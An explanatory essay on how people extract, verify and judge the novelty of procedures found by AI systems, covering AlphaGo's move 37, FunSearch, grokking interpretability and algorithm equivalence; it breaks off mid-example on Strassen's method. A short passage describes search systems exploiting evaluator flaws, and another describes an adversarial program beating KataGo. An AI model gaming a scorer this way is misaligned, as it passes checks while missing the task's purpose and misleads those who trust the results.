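# Learning new algorithms and strategies from AI systems, and verifying that they are new

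## What the claim says and the four questions inside it

A learned system is a program whose behaviour comes from training, on data or on its own play, rather than from rules that people wrote. Occasionally such a system produces a procedure (an algorithm, a game strategy, a plan, a way of proving something) that seems to be new. Claims to have found such a procedure come from board games, mathematics and computer science, and they tend to come with a second claim that people can learn the procedure or already have. Checking these claims is slow because someone has to extract the procedure from the program, confirm that it works, look for it in earlier books and papers, trace where the program got it, and test whether people can use it on their own.

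Nearly everyone cites the same example, a single move in a game of Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the Google-owned company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a professional with 18 world titles. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more of the board than the other. At move 37 of the second game AlphaGo, playing black, put a stone on the fifth line from the right-hand edge, diagonally next to a white stone on the fourth, a move called a shoulder hit. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of surprising results from machine learning, quotes David Silver, who was in Seoul for DeepMind, as saying that players learn from a very young age to play the shoulder hit only on the third or fourth line. A shoulder hit on the fifth line lets the opponent take solid territory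 along the fourth, which teachers thought was too much to give up.

Some players reasonably suspected a human slip. A programmer, Aja Huang, read AlphaGo's moves from a monitor and placed the stones by hand, according to RealKM's account of the match, so he could have misplaced one. The move also seemed unconnected to earlier play. *The Sadness and Beauty of Watching Google's AI Play Go* (Metz, 2016) reports that AlphaGo abandoned a group of stones in the lower half of the board to play it. Lee thought for nearly 15 minutes according to Metz, and for more than 12 according to *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (Dean, 2026). He resigned after 211 moves.

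AlphaGo's win does not show that the move decided the game, because there is no comparison with the same game without it. DeepMind's chief executive, Hassabis (2026), calls the move decisive in *From games to biology and beyond* because about a hundred moves later the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. The professional An Younggil, commenting at the time, called Lee's reply "exquisite", thought that control changed hands several times afterwards, and gave his highest praise to moves 151, 157 and 159.

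The game shows nothing about learning, because by the end of that afternoon people had only seen the move. A researcher whom the University of Toronto interviewed after the match said that the move had the potential to challenge long-held beliefs about Go. That was a hope about what players would do next, and only their later games could show whether they did it. Professional play has changed a good deal since.

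### How AlphaGo and AlphaZero choose a move

Go has exact rules and a single result at the end, so in principle a computer could solve it by trying every continuation. But with about 250 choices at each turn and about 150 turns, there are roughly 250^150, or 10^360, possible games, which is too many to try. AlphaGo avoids searching most of them by using two neural networks, which are functions with a very large number of values that training adjusts. Given a position, the policy network returns a probability for each possible move, and the value network estimates the chance of winning.

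Dean, who teaches the subject at Cornell, sets out how DeepMind trained them:

1. The policy network first learned to imitate people, from about 30 million moves by strong players on an online server. With no search to help it, this imitation network won 11% of its games against Pachi, an older Go program.
2. A copy of it then improved through self-play. It played over a million games against earlier versions of itself, and training made its moves more likely after a win and less likely after a loss. This version beat Pachi 85% of the time.
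3. The improved network played another 30 million games against itself, and the value network learned to predict who had won each one from a single position along the way.

During a game, AlphaGo combines these pieces in a tree search. The imitation network proposes moves from the current board, then replies to them, then replies to the replies. The value network scores the positions at the ends of these lines, and a faster, cruder policy plays some of them out to the end of the game to give a second estimate. The search gives more time to lines that look promising or that it has explored little so far, and AlphaGo plays the move that looks strongest after the search.

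This machinery explains a widely quoted number about move 37. After the match, Google announced that the move had a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming from a human player. Dean traces the figure to the imitation network, so it is a model's estimate of how often strong online players would choose that point in that position, not a count from old games. Google gave the same figure for move 78 of the fourth game, which Lee played in the only game he won. So a low figure from the imitation network means that people rarely play a move, not that they are unable to find it.

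The figure is more informative about AlphaGo. The imitation network also proposes the candidate moves, so the search (at least in the design Dean describes) started with a strong bias against move 37 and overcame it by examining what could follow. That is decent evidence that the move did not come from the human games in the training data.

The point is directly evident in the later programs, which trained without any human games. AlphaGo Zero (2017) dropped them, and AlphaZero (2018) applied the same method to chess and to shogi, the Japanese relative of chess. AlphaZero starts from the rules and random play. It plays itself, using a tree search at every move. Its network then trains to match the moves that the search preferred and to predict the winner, and the improved network makes the next round of searches better. Hassabis reports that AlphaZero mastered chess within hours and beat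 the best specialised programs of the time. The usual measure of playing strength is the Elo rating, which rises with wins and falls with losses. A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 76% against them.

### Four questions

On its page about AlphaGo, Google DeepMind credits move 37, in a single sentence, with helping to win the game and with having "upended centuries of traditional wisdom". Headline writers compress things in the same way. A sentence like that contains at least four questions:

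1. Does the procedure work?
2. Is it new to humanity?
3. Did the system originate it, or did it come from the training data or from the people who prompted the system?
4. Do people now have it, so that they can use it without the system?

The four questions can easily have different answers. Suppose a ferry company trains a program in a simulator to load vehicles, and the program finds an unusual order that puts the heaviest lorries on last. Loading takes nine minutes less every day for a month, so the procedure works. It isn't new, because a loadmaster in another port did the same in 1974 and described it in his logbook. The program did originate it, since it trained on simulated decks and never had the logbook. The crew haven't learned it, because they follow a printed plan each morning and go back to their old way of loading when the printer breaks. If the training data had included a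 scan of the logbook, it would be unclear whether the program originated the procedure, but the other three answers would not change.

The evidence for move 37 is uneven. AI Sensei's *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019) reports that KataGo, a later engine (a program that plays a board game and evaluates its positions), would have made one exchange elsewhere first and then played the same move. This is better evidence that the move works than the win is, though KataGo also learned by self-play and could share some of AlphaGo's errors. The main evidence that the move was new is the astonishment of experts. Professionals remember thousands of games, so their astonishment is some evidence, but it's a poor substitute for a search of the records. The evidence on the move's origin is the bias that AlphaGo's search had to overcome. The last question needs a test of people. The AI pioneer Donald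 Michie proposed a strict one, the "ultra-strong criterion", which requires a machine to teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than people who studied only the same examples.

### New to one mind and new in history

The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden described the difference between the second and third questions before AlphaGo, for both human and machine creativity. *Computer Models of Creativity* (Boden, 2009) defines creativity as the ability to generate ideas that are both novel and valuable, and separates two meanings of "novel". A P-creative idea (P for psychological) is new to the person who generates it, no matter how many other people have had it before. An H-creative idea (H for historical) is P-creative and has never occurred before in history.

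An idea meets the second definition only if it also meets the first. If a mathematician types a new idea into a prompt and the program writes it out at length, the idea may well be new in history, but it was not new to the program, so the program was not creative in either sense.

AlphaGo Zero produced both kinds of novelty in one training run. In an interview quoted by Dharna and colleagues, Silver recalls that over 40 days the program found joseki, the corner patterns that human players had refined over many centuries. These were new only to the program. Later in the same run, it replaced some of them with patterns that players did not know. The learning process was the same in both cases, and nothing in it shows when the program moved from rediscovery to discovery.

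Dharna and colleagues describe a still closer case. M-FOS, a learning method for repeated games between the same players, produced "extortion" strategies without prior knowledge of them. In these strategies, one player holds the other to the smaller share of any gain. Human theorists had found such strategies about ten years earlier, so M-FOS is credited with a rediscovery. Dharna and colleagues remark that with slightly different dates, it would have been recorded as a machine-first discovery. Whether a strategy is new in history therefore depends on dates and records, and inspecting the program cannot establish it. Searching the literature does little to show whether a strategy is new to the program, because that depends on the program's training and prompts.

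A published claim can answer one of these questions correctly and leave the other open. Hassabis writes that DeepMind's AI co-scientist analysed decades of literature and "independently arrived" at a hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance that researchers had spent years developing. By his own description, the hypothesis was not new in history. To say the program arrived at it "independently" is to claim that it was new to the program, and that claim needs its own evidence because the program had just analysed decades of the field's papers.

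### What humans know and what the machine knows

Been Kim, a researcher at Google DeepMind, uses a diagram of two overlapping circles. It appears in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of AlphaZero's chess that Kim co-wrote. One circle, H, is roughly what humans know, and the other, M, is what the machine knows. The overlap, M ∩ H, is what both know. H − M is what only humans know, and M − H is what only the machine knows, which is the part the researchers want. They complain that most attempts to explain neural networks try to force all of M into the overlap.

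Only some superhuman results belong in M − H. Schut and colleagues name three possible sources of superhuman ability: sheer computing power, a new way of reasoning over existing knowledge, and knowledge that people do not yet possess. They set the first aside. In this sense, people have nothing to learn from a chess program that wins only because it examines millions more lines than a person could. They give move 37 as a prominent example of machine-unique knowledge, and they hypothesize that M − H exists in chess too and that people can learn from it. Four grandmasters did get better at finding AlphaZero's moves after studying examples.

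The diagram is useful mostly for the fourth question, which becomes whether an item moves from M − H into the overlap. The fifth-line shoulder hit makes that move if players take it up and understand when to use it. But H is hard to define. It could mean what Lee Sedol knew, what the profession knew, or anything that any person ever wrote down. On the last reading, H includes the ferry loadmaster's trick, even though nobody at the company could use it. Schut and colleagues need something they can measure, so they use recorded human games as a stand-in for H and call a concept novel if it contains information that is present in AlphaZero's games and missing from the human ones. The diagram also doesn't show whether an item got into M by search or by copying. A false belief of the machine's belongs in neither circle, though from outside it can look just like an item in M − H.

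### What kind of thing is new

A claim that something is new must also specify whether it is a single move or answer, or a general method. Move 37 was a single move, played at one point in one position, and it gives no guidance about the next game. A general method does, because it covers every case of a given kind. Hassabis writes that AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that searches for better computer code, found a novel way to multiply matrices. That is a general method, since it works for whatever numbers the user puts in. People go from claiming a new move or answer to claiming a new method without noticing. When Silver says that move 37 is "part of Go knowledge now", he must mean a method, the habit of considering such shoulder hits in suitable positions, but the game in Seoul supplied only one instance of it.

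A concept differs in that it groups cases that people had not put together. Schut and colleagues define a concept as a unit of knowledge, stripped of irrelevant parts, that one agent can pass to another to help with a task. In their example, someone who understands the concept of a beak can use it to identify birds. A machine's concept may have no name in any human language, and Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue in *Position* that people will have to coin new words for such concepts in order to learn them.

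A method can also be old while the knowledge of why, or when, it works is new. In poker, for example, players usually bet up to about the size of the pot, so between 25 and 100 dollars into a pot of 100. Libratus, a program that beat top professionals in 2017, would sometimes bet around 10,000. Players already knew that such "overbets" were possible, but according to Noam Brown, who led the Libratus team, strong players ignored them because they associated them with bad players who went all in for no reason. Libratus showed that overbets are extremely effective in the right spots and with the right balance of strong hands and bluffs, because even an opponent with the second-best possible hand faces a hard decision. High-stakes players have since adopted them. This explanation of why overbets work comes from Brown, since the program gave the professionals only a log of the hands it had held,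 at the end of each day.

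## Getting a procedure out of a learned system and confirming that it works

Most learned systems give people as little to learn from as Libratus's log of poker hands. Anyone can copy the numbers inside a trained network and run it without learning how to bet in poker or where to place a stone in Go. To learn that, people need someone to turn the numbers, or the behaviour they produce, into steps a person could follow and check.

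Researchers get a procedure out of a learned system in three main ways. They have the system write its procedure as a program, they watch what it does and describe the patterns, or they examine the network's internals to work out what it computes.

### Having the system write code

Romera-Paredes, Barekatain and colleagues (2023) took the first way with FunSearch, which they described in *Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models*. The user supplies an evaluator, which is a program that scores any candidate solution, and a skeleton program with one function left open for improvement. FunSearch then repeats a loop:

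1. It takes a few high-scoring versions of the function from its store and puts them into a prompt.
2. A language model writes a new version.
3. The evaluator runs the new version and scores it, and FunSearch throws out anything that crashes or breaks the rules.
4. The survivors go into the store, where they can appear in later prompts.

The language model can be wrong nearly all the time, since bad programs cost only the time it takes to run them.

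One of the test problems was about cap sets. In eight dimensions, a point is a list of eight digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a cap set is a collection of these points with no three on a line. The largest one known had 496 points, and FunSearch wrote a short program that builds one with 512. This is easy to check because any two points determine the third point on their line, so a computer can go through all 130,816 pairs and confirm that the third point is never in the collection.

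The output was a program and not just a list of 512 points, so people could read it and learn from it. In a small example of such learning, the researchers noticed that a program FunSearch had written for a related construction treated groups of coordinates symmetrically. They then restricted the search to symmetric solutions and got better results.

AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues presented in 2025, runs the same kind of loop on a larger scale. FunSearch improves one short function, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of up to hundreds of lines and can spend hours evaluating a candidate. This loop produced its matrix multiplication method.

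The weak point is the evaluator, because the search keeps whatever scores well, including programs that exploit a mistake in the scoring. Dharna and colleagues collect many cases of learned systems that satisfy an objective as written but miss its purpose. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with AlphaEvolve. If a function has to stay positive on a whole interval but the evaluator checks it at only a thousand points, the search may well return a function that dips below zero between two of them. The method also needs a problem that a computer can score. Finally, a program of several hundred lines can work perfectly without giving its reader any idea why.

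### Describing what the system does

AlphaZero doesn't write programs, so people who want to learn its chess have mostly studied its games. Matthew Sadler, a grandmaster, and Natasha Regan, a Women's International Master, did this at length in *Game Changer* (2019), using games between AlphaZero and the engine Stockfish. One pattern they described is that AlphaZero often pushes a rook's pawn, a pawn on the edge of the board, deep into the opponent's half, next to the enemy king. There the pawn takes squares away from the king and can remain a problem for the opponent well into the endgame.

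In this method, an expert studies the system's games and names a pattern, such as a pawn march, with examples. Players can use this straight away. But AlphaZero pushed the pawn in positions where its search favoured the push, and the name leaves out those conditions. The expert also knows who won each game, and so can easily pick out the pawn marches that worked and credit the wins to them. A fairer test would ask the expert to predict whether AlphaZero will push the pawn in positions the expert hasn't seen.

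A computer can also do some of the describing. In *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, Krishnan, Potts and colleagues write chess tactics as logical rules. Their rule for a fork, for example, requires a move after which the moved piece attacks two different squares. Their program learned rules from 1,297 moves by beginners and was tested on 100 further moves it had not seen. The rules imitated the beginners better than random play did, but random play is a weak baseline. The same team had a transformer (the type of network behind language models) write programs to steer a robot around a grid, and these matched or beat an earlier method on five of six tasks. Although the rules and programs are readable in principle, the team left open whether a person who reads them plays any better.

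### Taking a network apart

The third way is to reverse-engineer the network itself, which is called mechanistic interpretability. In the standard example, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small, one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. Modular addition works like a clock, where counting past the end returns to the start. For example, 5 + 4 is 2 modulo 7, because 9 − 7 = 2.

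There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible pairs, and the network saw 30% of them in training. It quickly memorised those and failed on the rest. Then, after around 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". Memorising the training pairs would not give the network answers for the unseen ones, so it must have found some rule, but the accuracy figure does not show what the rule is.

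Nanda and colleagues found that the network was doing trigonometry. For inputs a and b, it gives every possible answer c a score close to a weighted sum of waves:

score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

Here p is the modulus, and the sum runs over several whole numbers k, called frequencies. The formula omits the weights for simplicity. If c is the right answer, a + b − c is a multiple of p, so every angle is a whole number of turns and every cosine equals 1. If c is wrong, the cosines have different values and mostly cancel.

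With p = 7, a = 5 and b = 4, and with k = 1, 2 and 3, the scores come out like this:

| c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

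The wrong answers all get exactly −0.5 because, for a wrong c, the seven cosines for k = 0 to 6 add up to zero. The cosine for k = 0 is 1, and the other six come in equal pairs (1 with 6, 2 with 5, 3 with 4). So twice the total in the table plus 1 is zero, and the total is −0.5.

The columns also show why one wave is not enough. The first wave gives 1 to the right answer, 2, but it also gives 0.62 to 1 and 3. The second wave has the same problem with 5 and 6, and the third with 0 and 4. Because each wave gives high scores to different wrong answers, only the right answer has a high total when the waves are added. The network for 113 relied on just five of the 56 available frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52).

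According to Nanda and colleagues, the network gets there in three steps:

1. It turns a and b into sines and cosines at each of its frequencies.
2. It multiplies these together to get the waves for the sum, using the identity cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and its partner for the sine.
3. It combines the result with the sine and cosine of each candidate c, and adds up over the frequencies.

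A formula could fit the outputs by coincidence, so the researchers also tested it by altering the network. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's output made its performance clearly worse, while removing everything except the five cut the loss (the measure of error used in training) by 70%. They also replaced 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer with simple formulas in sines and cosines, without changing the accuracy.

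The discovery was that this network used waves to add modulo 113. The trigonometry was already known, and there is a much easier way to do the addition. Extraction can therefore teach us something new about a machine without giving us a new procedure.

It can also fail because researchers are looking for the wrong thing. Networks learn modular multiplication too, but when people looked for waves in those networks, they found a mess in which every frequency was present. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces the mess to the choice of waves, which suited addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. Since 5 is the fifth power and 4 is the fourth, you can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 9, then subtracting 6 because the powers repeat every six places. This gives the third power, which is 6. (Directly, 5 × 4 = 20, and 20 − 14 = 6.)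 When the analysis relabels each number by its exponent, a few clean waves appear again, showing that the network multiplies by adding exponents.

### Rival accounts of the same networks

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks on addition modulo 59 and argued in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some of them use a different algorithm from the one Nanda and colleagues described. Both algorithms place the numbers around a circle. In the one Nanda and colleagues described, called the "clock", the network adds the angles of a and b. In the other, called the "pizza", it takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two points. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can get the answer from the slice of the circle that the midpoint falls in.

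The pizza's weakness is that the midpoint doesn't identify the sum when the two numbers are opposite each other on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite, and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints land exactly in the centre although the sums are 8 and 10. In general, the pizza multiplies each wave by |cos(πk(a − b)/p)|, which shrinks as the two points move apart on that wave's circle. In the example modulo 7, both 1 + 1 and 5 + 4 make 2. The clock gives the right answer a score of 3 in both cases, but the pizza gives it 3 for 1 + 1 and only about 1.75 for 5 + 4.

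Zhong and colleagues measured how strongly the scores depended on the distance between a and b in a standard transformer and in one with fixed attention (attention sets how much weight each input gets). The scores of the network with fixed attention depended strongly on this distance. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in that network's scores, and the clock formula for about 75%. The standard network's scores depended much less on the distance, so they classed it as a clock.

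McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) later challenged this view in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, arguing that clocks and pizzas are two implementations of one algorithm. They compare it to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which gives a way to find a number from its remainders. For example, the only number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In their account, each frequency narrows the answer down to a set of candidates, and only the right answer is in all the sets. The near-mistakes in the table above work roughly this way. They also find that the number of frequencies grows only logarithmically with the modulus.

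In a follow-up, *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) downloaded trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analyzed all the neurons sharing a frequency as one group. In the first layer, the supposed clock had the same flat disc as the pizza. They repeated the comparison on hundreds of newly trained networks, found the two designs almost indistinguishable, and concluded that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice".

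The evidence for the shared disc is strong, but it concerns the first layer of neurons. Zhong and colleagues mostly measured the networks' final outputs, and two networks could share a first layer and still differ later. Some of the dispute is also about how different two computations must be to count as two algorithms, which no measurement can settle. All sides agree on the circles and the frequencies, but they disagree about how the network combines a and b.

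### Tests that tell the accounts apart

A second dispute produced better tests, in which a network has to combine shuffles. Five cards can be in 120 orders, so there are 120 possible shuffles, and doing one after another always has the same effect as a single one of the 120. The network takes two shuffles as input and must identify that single shuffle. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the same task, trains on 40% of the 14,400 pairs and keeps the other 8,640 for testing. The test pairs are new combinations of shuffles the network saw in training, so it can pass only by learning the rule.

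Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, argued that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix (a grid of numbers) and multiplies the matrices. Mathematicians call this mapping from shuffles to matrices a representation. Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, rebuilt the set-up and concluded instead that the neurons sort shuffles into cosets, which are families such as "all shuffles that send card 1 to position 5". A neuron fires when the combined shuffle is certainly outside its family, and 25 such families are enough to identify any shuffle.

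Much of the evidence fits both accounts. For instance, the network's activity correlates with the matrices, but Stander and colleagues prove that sorting into cosets would produce the same correlation. Deciding between the accounts requires an intervention for which they predict different results.

Stander and colleagues got theirs from the details of the coset account. It has each neuron add one number for the first shuffle to one number for the second, and the two cancel to zero when the result is in the family. Only zero or not zero should matter, so they tried the following on 128 trained networks:

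- When they flipped the sign of the numbers for one of the two shuffles, accuracy fell to 0%.
- When they flipped both signs, accuracy stayed at 100%.
- A neuron normally outputs zero for any negative total. When they made it output the size of the total instead, ignoring the sign, accuracy stayed at 100% and the loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to about 4 × 10⁻¹³.

The last result is the most convincing. Changing a part that a network was trained with usually makes it worse, but here the change improved the network, which the coset account predicts and the matrix account gives no reason to expect.

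Even so, the coset account was incomplete. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) found structure that both teams had missed and combined the two accounts into a third. They also applied a stricter test, which Gross and colleagues (2024) had already used on a different task. Anyone can measure a small network's accuracy by running it on every input, but someone who understands the network should be able to guarantee its accuracy with less work, by using the explanation to skip most of the cases. The earlier explanations gave no useful guarantee, while the new one gave a guarantee three times faster than running every input. Although it is the best available account of one of the simplest tasks in the field, it guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for only 45% of the networks.

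Interventions also rely on assumptions. In activation patching, a common intervention, researchers replace part of a network's activity with the activity from a different input and see whether the output changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that this assumes, among other things, that the patch doesn't activate a dormant circuit elsewhere in the network. Researchers can also set a neuron to zero, but the neuron may never be zero in normal use. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that, in language models, zeroing neurons and replacing their values with ones from other inputs "disagree completely about the same neurons."

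A network may not have a single correct explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list every candidate explanation. They found several circuits that reproduced the same behaviour, and several algorithms that passed the causal tests for the same network. Researchers who claim to have extracted "the" algorithm from a network should therefore say which alternatives they tested and ruled out.

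### Findings from biological networks

Researchers hope that examining a network's internal activity can also teach people something about the world. Biology is a natural place to try, because networks now train on more DNA and protein sequences than anyone could study. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder, a second network that converts the first one's activity into a long list of features. Only a few features are active at any time, and ideally each represents one concept.

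*InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2025) applied this to a network trained on proteins and found features that matched known binding sites and structural motifs. In one case, a feature for a known motif responded to a protein whose database entry lacked that motif, and a second database listed the motif there. This is good evidence of a gap in the first database, but not of new biology. Brixi and colleagues (2025) found a feature in Evo 2, a network trained on DNA, that responds to viral DNA inside bacterial genomes. They confirmed it by showing that it matched what biologists had already marked, so it is a rediscovery.

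In January 2026, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biology company Prima Mente reported on a network that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They concluded that it relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which they describe as a new class of marker for the disease. They also report that a simpler classifier built on this idea worked on a separate group of patients. This is a sensible test because it doesn't depend on having interpreted the network correctly. But the result is a statistical association reported by the companies involved. It is far from a clinical test, and it doesn't explain why the lengths would differ.

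So the finding that would be new to biologists is also the one with the least confirmation behind it.

### Checking that a procedure works

People can check an extracted procedure without knowing where it came from. The kind of check depends on the procedure, and the strongest is a proof. For example, a computer can prove that a method for multiplying matrices is correct by expanding its formulas and comparing them exactly with the standard ones.

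Longer proofs can contain mistakes that readers miss. Lean, a language for writing mathematics in a form that a computer can check, catches most of these. A small core program checks every step, so it makes no difference whether a mathematician or a language model wrote the proof. Several AI solutions to Erdős problems now have Lean proofs. Lean cannot check whether the formal statement means what people think it means. For example, 3 − 5 equals 0 in Lean's natural numbers, because they don't include negative numbers. Someone who forgets this can correctly prove a different theorem from the one they intended.

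If there are few enough cases, a computer can test the procedure on all of them. This works for the 12,769 sums modulo 113 and for chess positions with seven or fewer pieces, which programmers have solved. An exhaustive test shows whether a procedure gives the right answers, but it doesn't confirm an explanation of how a network gets them.

A strategy for a full game of chess or Go cannot be proved correct or tested exhaustively, so people play it against opponents or evaluate it with a strong engine. Both methods cover only a sample of play, and the results depend heavily on which opponents are in the sample. An engine trained by self-play has mostly played opponents like itself, and it can share their weaknesses.

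### The cyclic attack on KataGo

The clearest demonstration comes from KataGo, the engine that rated move 37 as a good move. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a second program trained solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, without playing Go well.

In Go, a player captures a group of stones by filling all the empty points next to it. The attacking program lets KataGo surround a small group of the attacker's stones, so that KataGo's stones form a ring, and then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo evaluates the ring as safe until it is too late to save it, then loses a huge number of stones and the game. The attack also worked on other strong engines that were not used in the training.

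Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, studied the program's games and learned to do this himself. He then won 14 of 15 games against a bot based on KataGo, without computer help during play. He had extracted a procedure that a learned system found, and he could use it without that system. The procedure is of little use against people, because they see the threat to the ring.

It also shows that an engine's evaluation can be wrong. KataGo was far stronger than any human and had played millions of games against itself, but it badly misjudged a type of position that an amateur can judge correctly. Its favorable evaluation of move 37 is still good evidence, since the known flaw involves an unusual shape. But nobody knew about the flaw until someone trained a program to look for it.

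Attempts to repair the flaw have had limited success. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, tested three defences. The first was the work of KataGo's developers, who had added examples of the trick to its training. New attacking programs beat that version in 91% of games. For the second, the researchers trained attacker and defender against each other in repeated rounds, but a new attacker still won 81% of games. The third was an engine they built on a different type of network, which lost 78% of games. The defences stopped some of the old attacks, but most of the reliable new ones were variations on the same ring.

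## Deciding when two procedures are the same

We can't say whether a procedure is new until we decide which differences are enough to make it a different procedure. Calling the later attacks on KataGo variations on the same ring treats them all as one procedure. Someone who counted every different sequence of moves as a separate procedure would call each attack new, even while agreeing about everything that happened on the board. The dispute over clocks and pizzas had the same problem.

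### Why there is no general definition

People usually think of an algorithm as something that several programs can have in common. Two programs in different languages can express the same algorithm, while quicksort and mergesort are different algorithms even though both sort a list. Making this idea exact would require an equivalence relation, a rule that divides all programs into groups and counts everything in a group as the same. Such a rule must be transitive, meaning that if A is the same as B and B is the same as C, then A is the same as C.

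Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no such rule matches what people mean by "the same algorithm". One of their examples is Euclid's algorithm, which finds the largest number that divides two given numbers. Here are three versions at work on 48 and 18:

- By division, the program replaces the larger number with the remainder after dividing it by the smaller. It goes from (48, 18) to (18, 12) to (12, 6), and stops because 6 divides 12.
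- By subtraction, it takes the smaller number from the larger until they are equal. It goes through (48, 18), (30, 18), (18, 12), (12, 6) and (6, 6).
- By nearest multiple, it uses the distance from the larger number to the closest multiple of the smaller. The closest multiple of 18 to 48 is 54, which is 6 away, so it goes straight from (48, 18) to (18, 6) and stops.

All of them give 6. Euclid described the subtraction version, textbooks usually print the division version, and people call all of them the Euclidean algorithm. But the subtraction version is slower, and a child who has not learned to divide can still do it.

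Another program for the same task is harder to classify. It keeps 48 and 18 unchanged and tracks a single candidate answer, which starts at 18. Whenever the candidate fails to divide one of the two numbers, the program replaces it with the remainder. The candidate goes 18, 12, 6, just as the smaller number does in the division version. Blass and colleagues still think this program is really different, because it comes from a different idea. The sequences do differ for 13 and 21, where the smaller number in the division version goes 13, 8, 5, 3, 2, 1 and the candidate skips the 2.

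Which of these differences matter depends on the purpose of the comparison. A programmer may care about speed or memory, while a mathematician who wants to extend the method from numbers to polynomials cares about the idea behind it. Blass and colleagues also point out that an algorithm's inventor is more likely than someone who later modifies it to say that the modified version is the same algorithm. People who announce discoveries, like those who modify an algorithm, have an incentive to call their version new.

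Fixing one person and one purpose still doesn't guarantee a transitive rule. Blass puts exam papers in alphabetical order by splitting the stack into small piles, sorting each pile by inserting papers one at a time, and merging the piles in pairs. With piles of one paper this is mergesort, and with a single pile it is insertion sort. A slightly larger pile looks like a detail, yet enough such details turn one well-known algorithm into another. For 64 papers, the greatest number of comparisons he could need is:

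| Papers per pile | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 321 | 321 | 337 | 409 | 605 | 1,055 | 2,016 |

### Choosing a definition anyway

Udi Boker suggested a strict rule to Blass and colleagues, under which two programs express the same algorithm when they have the same possible states, start in the same ones and make the same change at every step. *Interactive Small-Step Algorithms I* (2007) uses a definition of this kind, meant for algorithms that behave identically in all possible situations. The rule is exact and transitive, but it separates all the versions of Euclid's algorithm, and even two copies of one program that use different variable names, so almost any procedure would count as new.

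The loosest rule counts programs as the same algorithm if they always give the same output for the same input. By that rule, all correct sorting programs are the same algorithm, so none written after the first counts as new. Noson Yanofsky looked for a stricter rule in *Towards a Definition of an Algorithm*, where he lists changes that leave a program "essentially the same" and groups together programs that differ only by those changes. He concedes that the choice of changes is subjective, and his later *Galois Theory of Algorithms* (2010) calls the list a single tentative answer.

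That concession suggests the best reply, which is to choose a rule that suits the purpose and publish it with the claim. Blass and colleagues expect any worthwhile notion of sameness to suit a particular purpose. They doubt that even one person's judgements for a single purpose would be transitive, but a written rule can be transitive where those judgements are not. The rule "same greatest number of comparisons" groups piles of one and two papers together and separates all the other columns of the table. For Euclid's algorithm, "same sequence of pairs" separates the three versions, while "same answer" merges them. Each rule is somewhat arbitrary, but anyone can check what follows from it.

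### Strassen's seven products

Matrix multiplication is a good test because its specialists do state their rules, at least in the technical papers. To get one entry of the product AB of two matrices, you go along a row of A and down a column of B, multiply the numbers in pairs and add up the results. For 2×2 matrices this takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven:

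- p₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- p₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂)b₁₁
- p₃ = a₁₁(b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- p₄ = a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- p₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂
- p₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- p₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

The entries of the product are then:

- c₁₁ = p₁ + p₄ − p₅ + p₇
- c₁₂ = p₃ + p₅
- c₂₁ = p₂ + p₄
- c₂₂ = p₁ − p₂ + p₃ + p₆

To check c₁₁, write out its four parts:

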